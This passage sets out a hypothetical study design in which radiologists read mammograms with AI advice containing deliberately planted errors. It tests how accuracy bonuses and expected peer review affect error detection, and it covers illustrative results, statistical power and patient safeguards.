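Suppose 120 radiologists each read about 2,400 mammograms over eight weeks as part of their usual work. The researchers mix in 40 old mammograms from another region, with known outcomes. Half of these show cancer. The AI advising the radiologists wrongly marks ten of the cancers as normal and ten of the healthy breasts as suspicious.

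The radiologists know that some mammograms are old and some advice is deliberately wrong, but they don't know which ones, so they have to treat every case as though a patient depends on it. The software removes the old cases before anyone contacts a patient.

The researchers randomly divide the radiologists at each site into four groups. Half of the radiologists receive a fixed fee, and half earn a bonus for each old mammogram they classify correctly. The fixed fee equals the average bonus, so the two halves differ in what their pay depends on rather than how much they earn on average. The bonus shouldn't be much larger for finding a cancer than for recognising a healthy breast, because a large difference could lead radiologists to send too many healthy women for further tests.

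Half of each pay group also expects to explain how they read six of the old mammograms. They will talk to a radiologist from another hospital whose opinion of AI they don't know. The others have an equally long conversation about the software. Everyone reads the same instruction to look out for the AI's mistakes, so those who expect to explain their readings aren't also given a new goal.

The table shows one possible result, using made-up numbers:

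| Planted errors caught | No review expected | Review expected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 50% | 62% |
| Accuracy bonus | 60% | 63% |

Here, the bonus helps by 10 points when nobody will review the radiologists' decisions, but by only 1 point when someone will. So an experiment with anonymous online workers might greatly overstate what a bonus would achieve in a hospital where colleagues already question each other's decisions. As with the airline pilots, some radiologists may feel judged even without the extra review, so the researchers should measure beforehand how judged they feel.

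The researchers would also record how often radiologists reject correct advice. Each week, all the radiologists, including those who had stopped using the AI, would rate their trust in it and estimate the chance that its next alert is right. This would avoid the gap in the data that dropout left in the gig-driver study.

The study would need to be large. Suppose radiologists' true rates of catching errors typically differ by about 15 percentage points, and each sees 20 planted errors. With 120 radiologists, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 10 points from either pay or review. But it could reliably detect a difference between the bonus's effect with and without review only if that difference were at least about 19 points. To detect the 9-point difference in the table, it would need about 540 radiologists, more than four times as many as took part in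 the German study.

To test whether realistic work changes the results, each radiologist would also read another 40 old mammograms in a single session, knowing that none belonged to a current patient. The pay and review rules would stay the same. Half of the radiologists would do this session before the eight weeks and half afterwards. If the bonus improved error detection by 10 points in the session but by only 2 points during normal work, the session would have overstated the bonus's effect at work.

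The design still has weaknesses. The old cases would more than double the share of mammograms that show cancer, which could make radiologists more alert than usual. Colleagues in different groups might also discuss the study with each other, which would make the groups more alike.

The planted errors could harm real patients by making radiologists ignore correct alerts. A second radiologist should therefore read every current patient's mammogram without the AI. An independent committee should also monitor how many cancers the programme finds, and stop the study if there are fewer than expected.
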